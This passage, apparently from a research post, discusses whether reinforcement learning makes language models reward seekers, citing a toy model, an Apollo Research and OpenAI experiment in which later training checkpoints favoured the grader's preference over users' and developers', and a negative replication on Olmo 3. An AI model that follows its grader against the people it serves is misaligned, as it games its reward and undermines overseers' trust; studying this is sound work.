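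A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. When reward-seeking reasoning is rarer at the start, training must be more varied for it to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The negative result shows that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always produce a measurable shift towards the grader, but it doesn't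 refute the original result, because the two models were trained differently.
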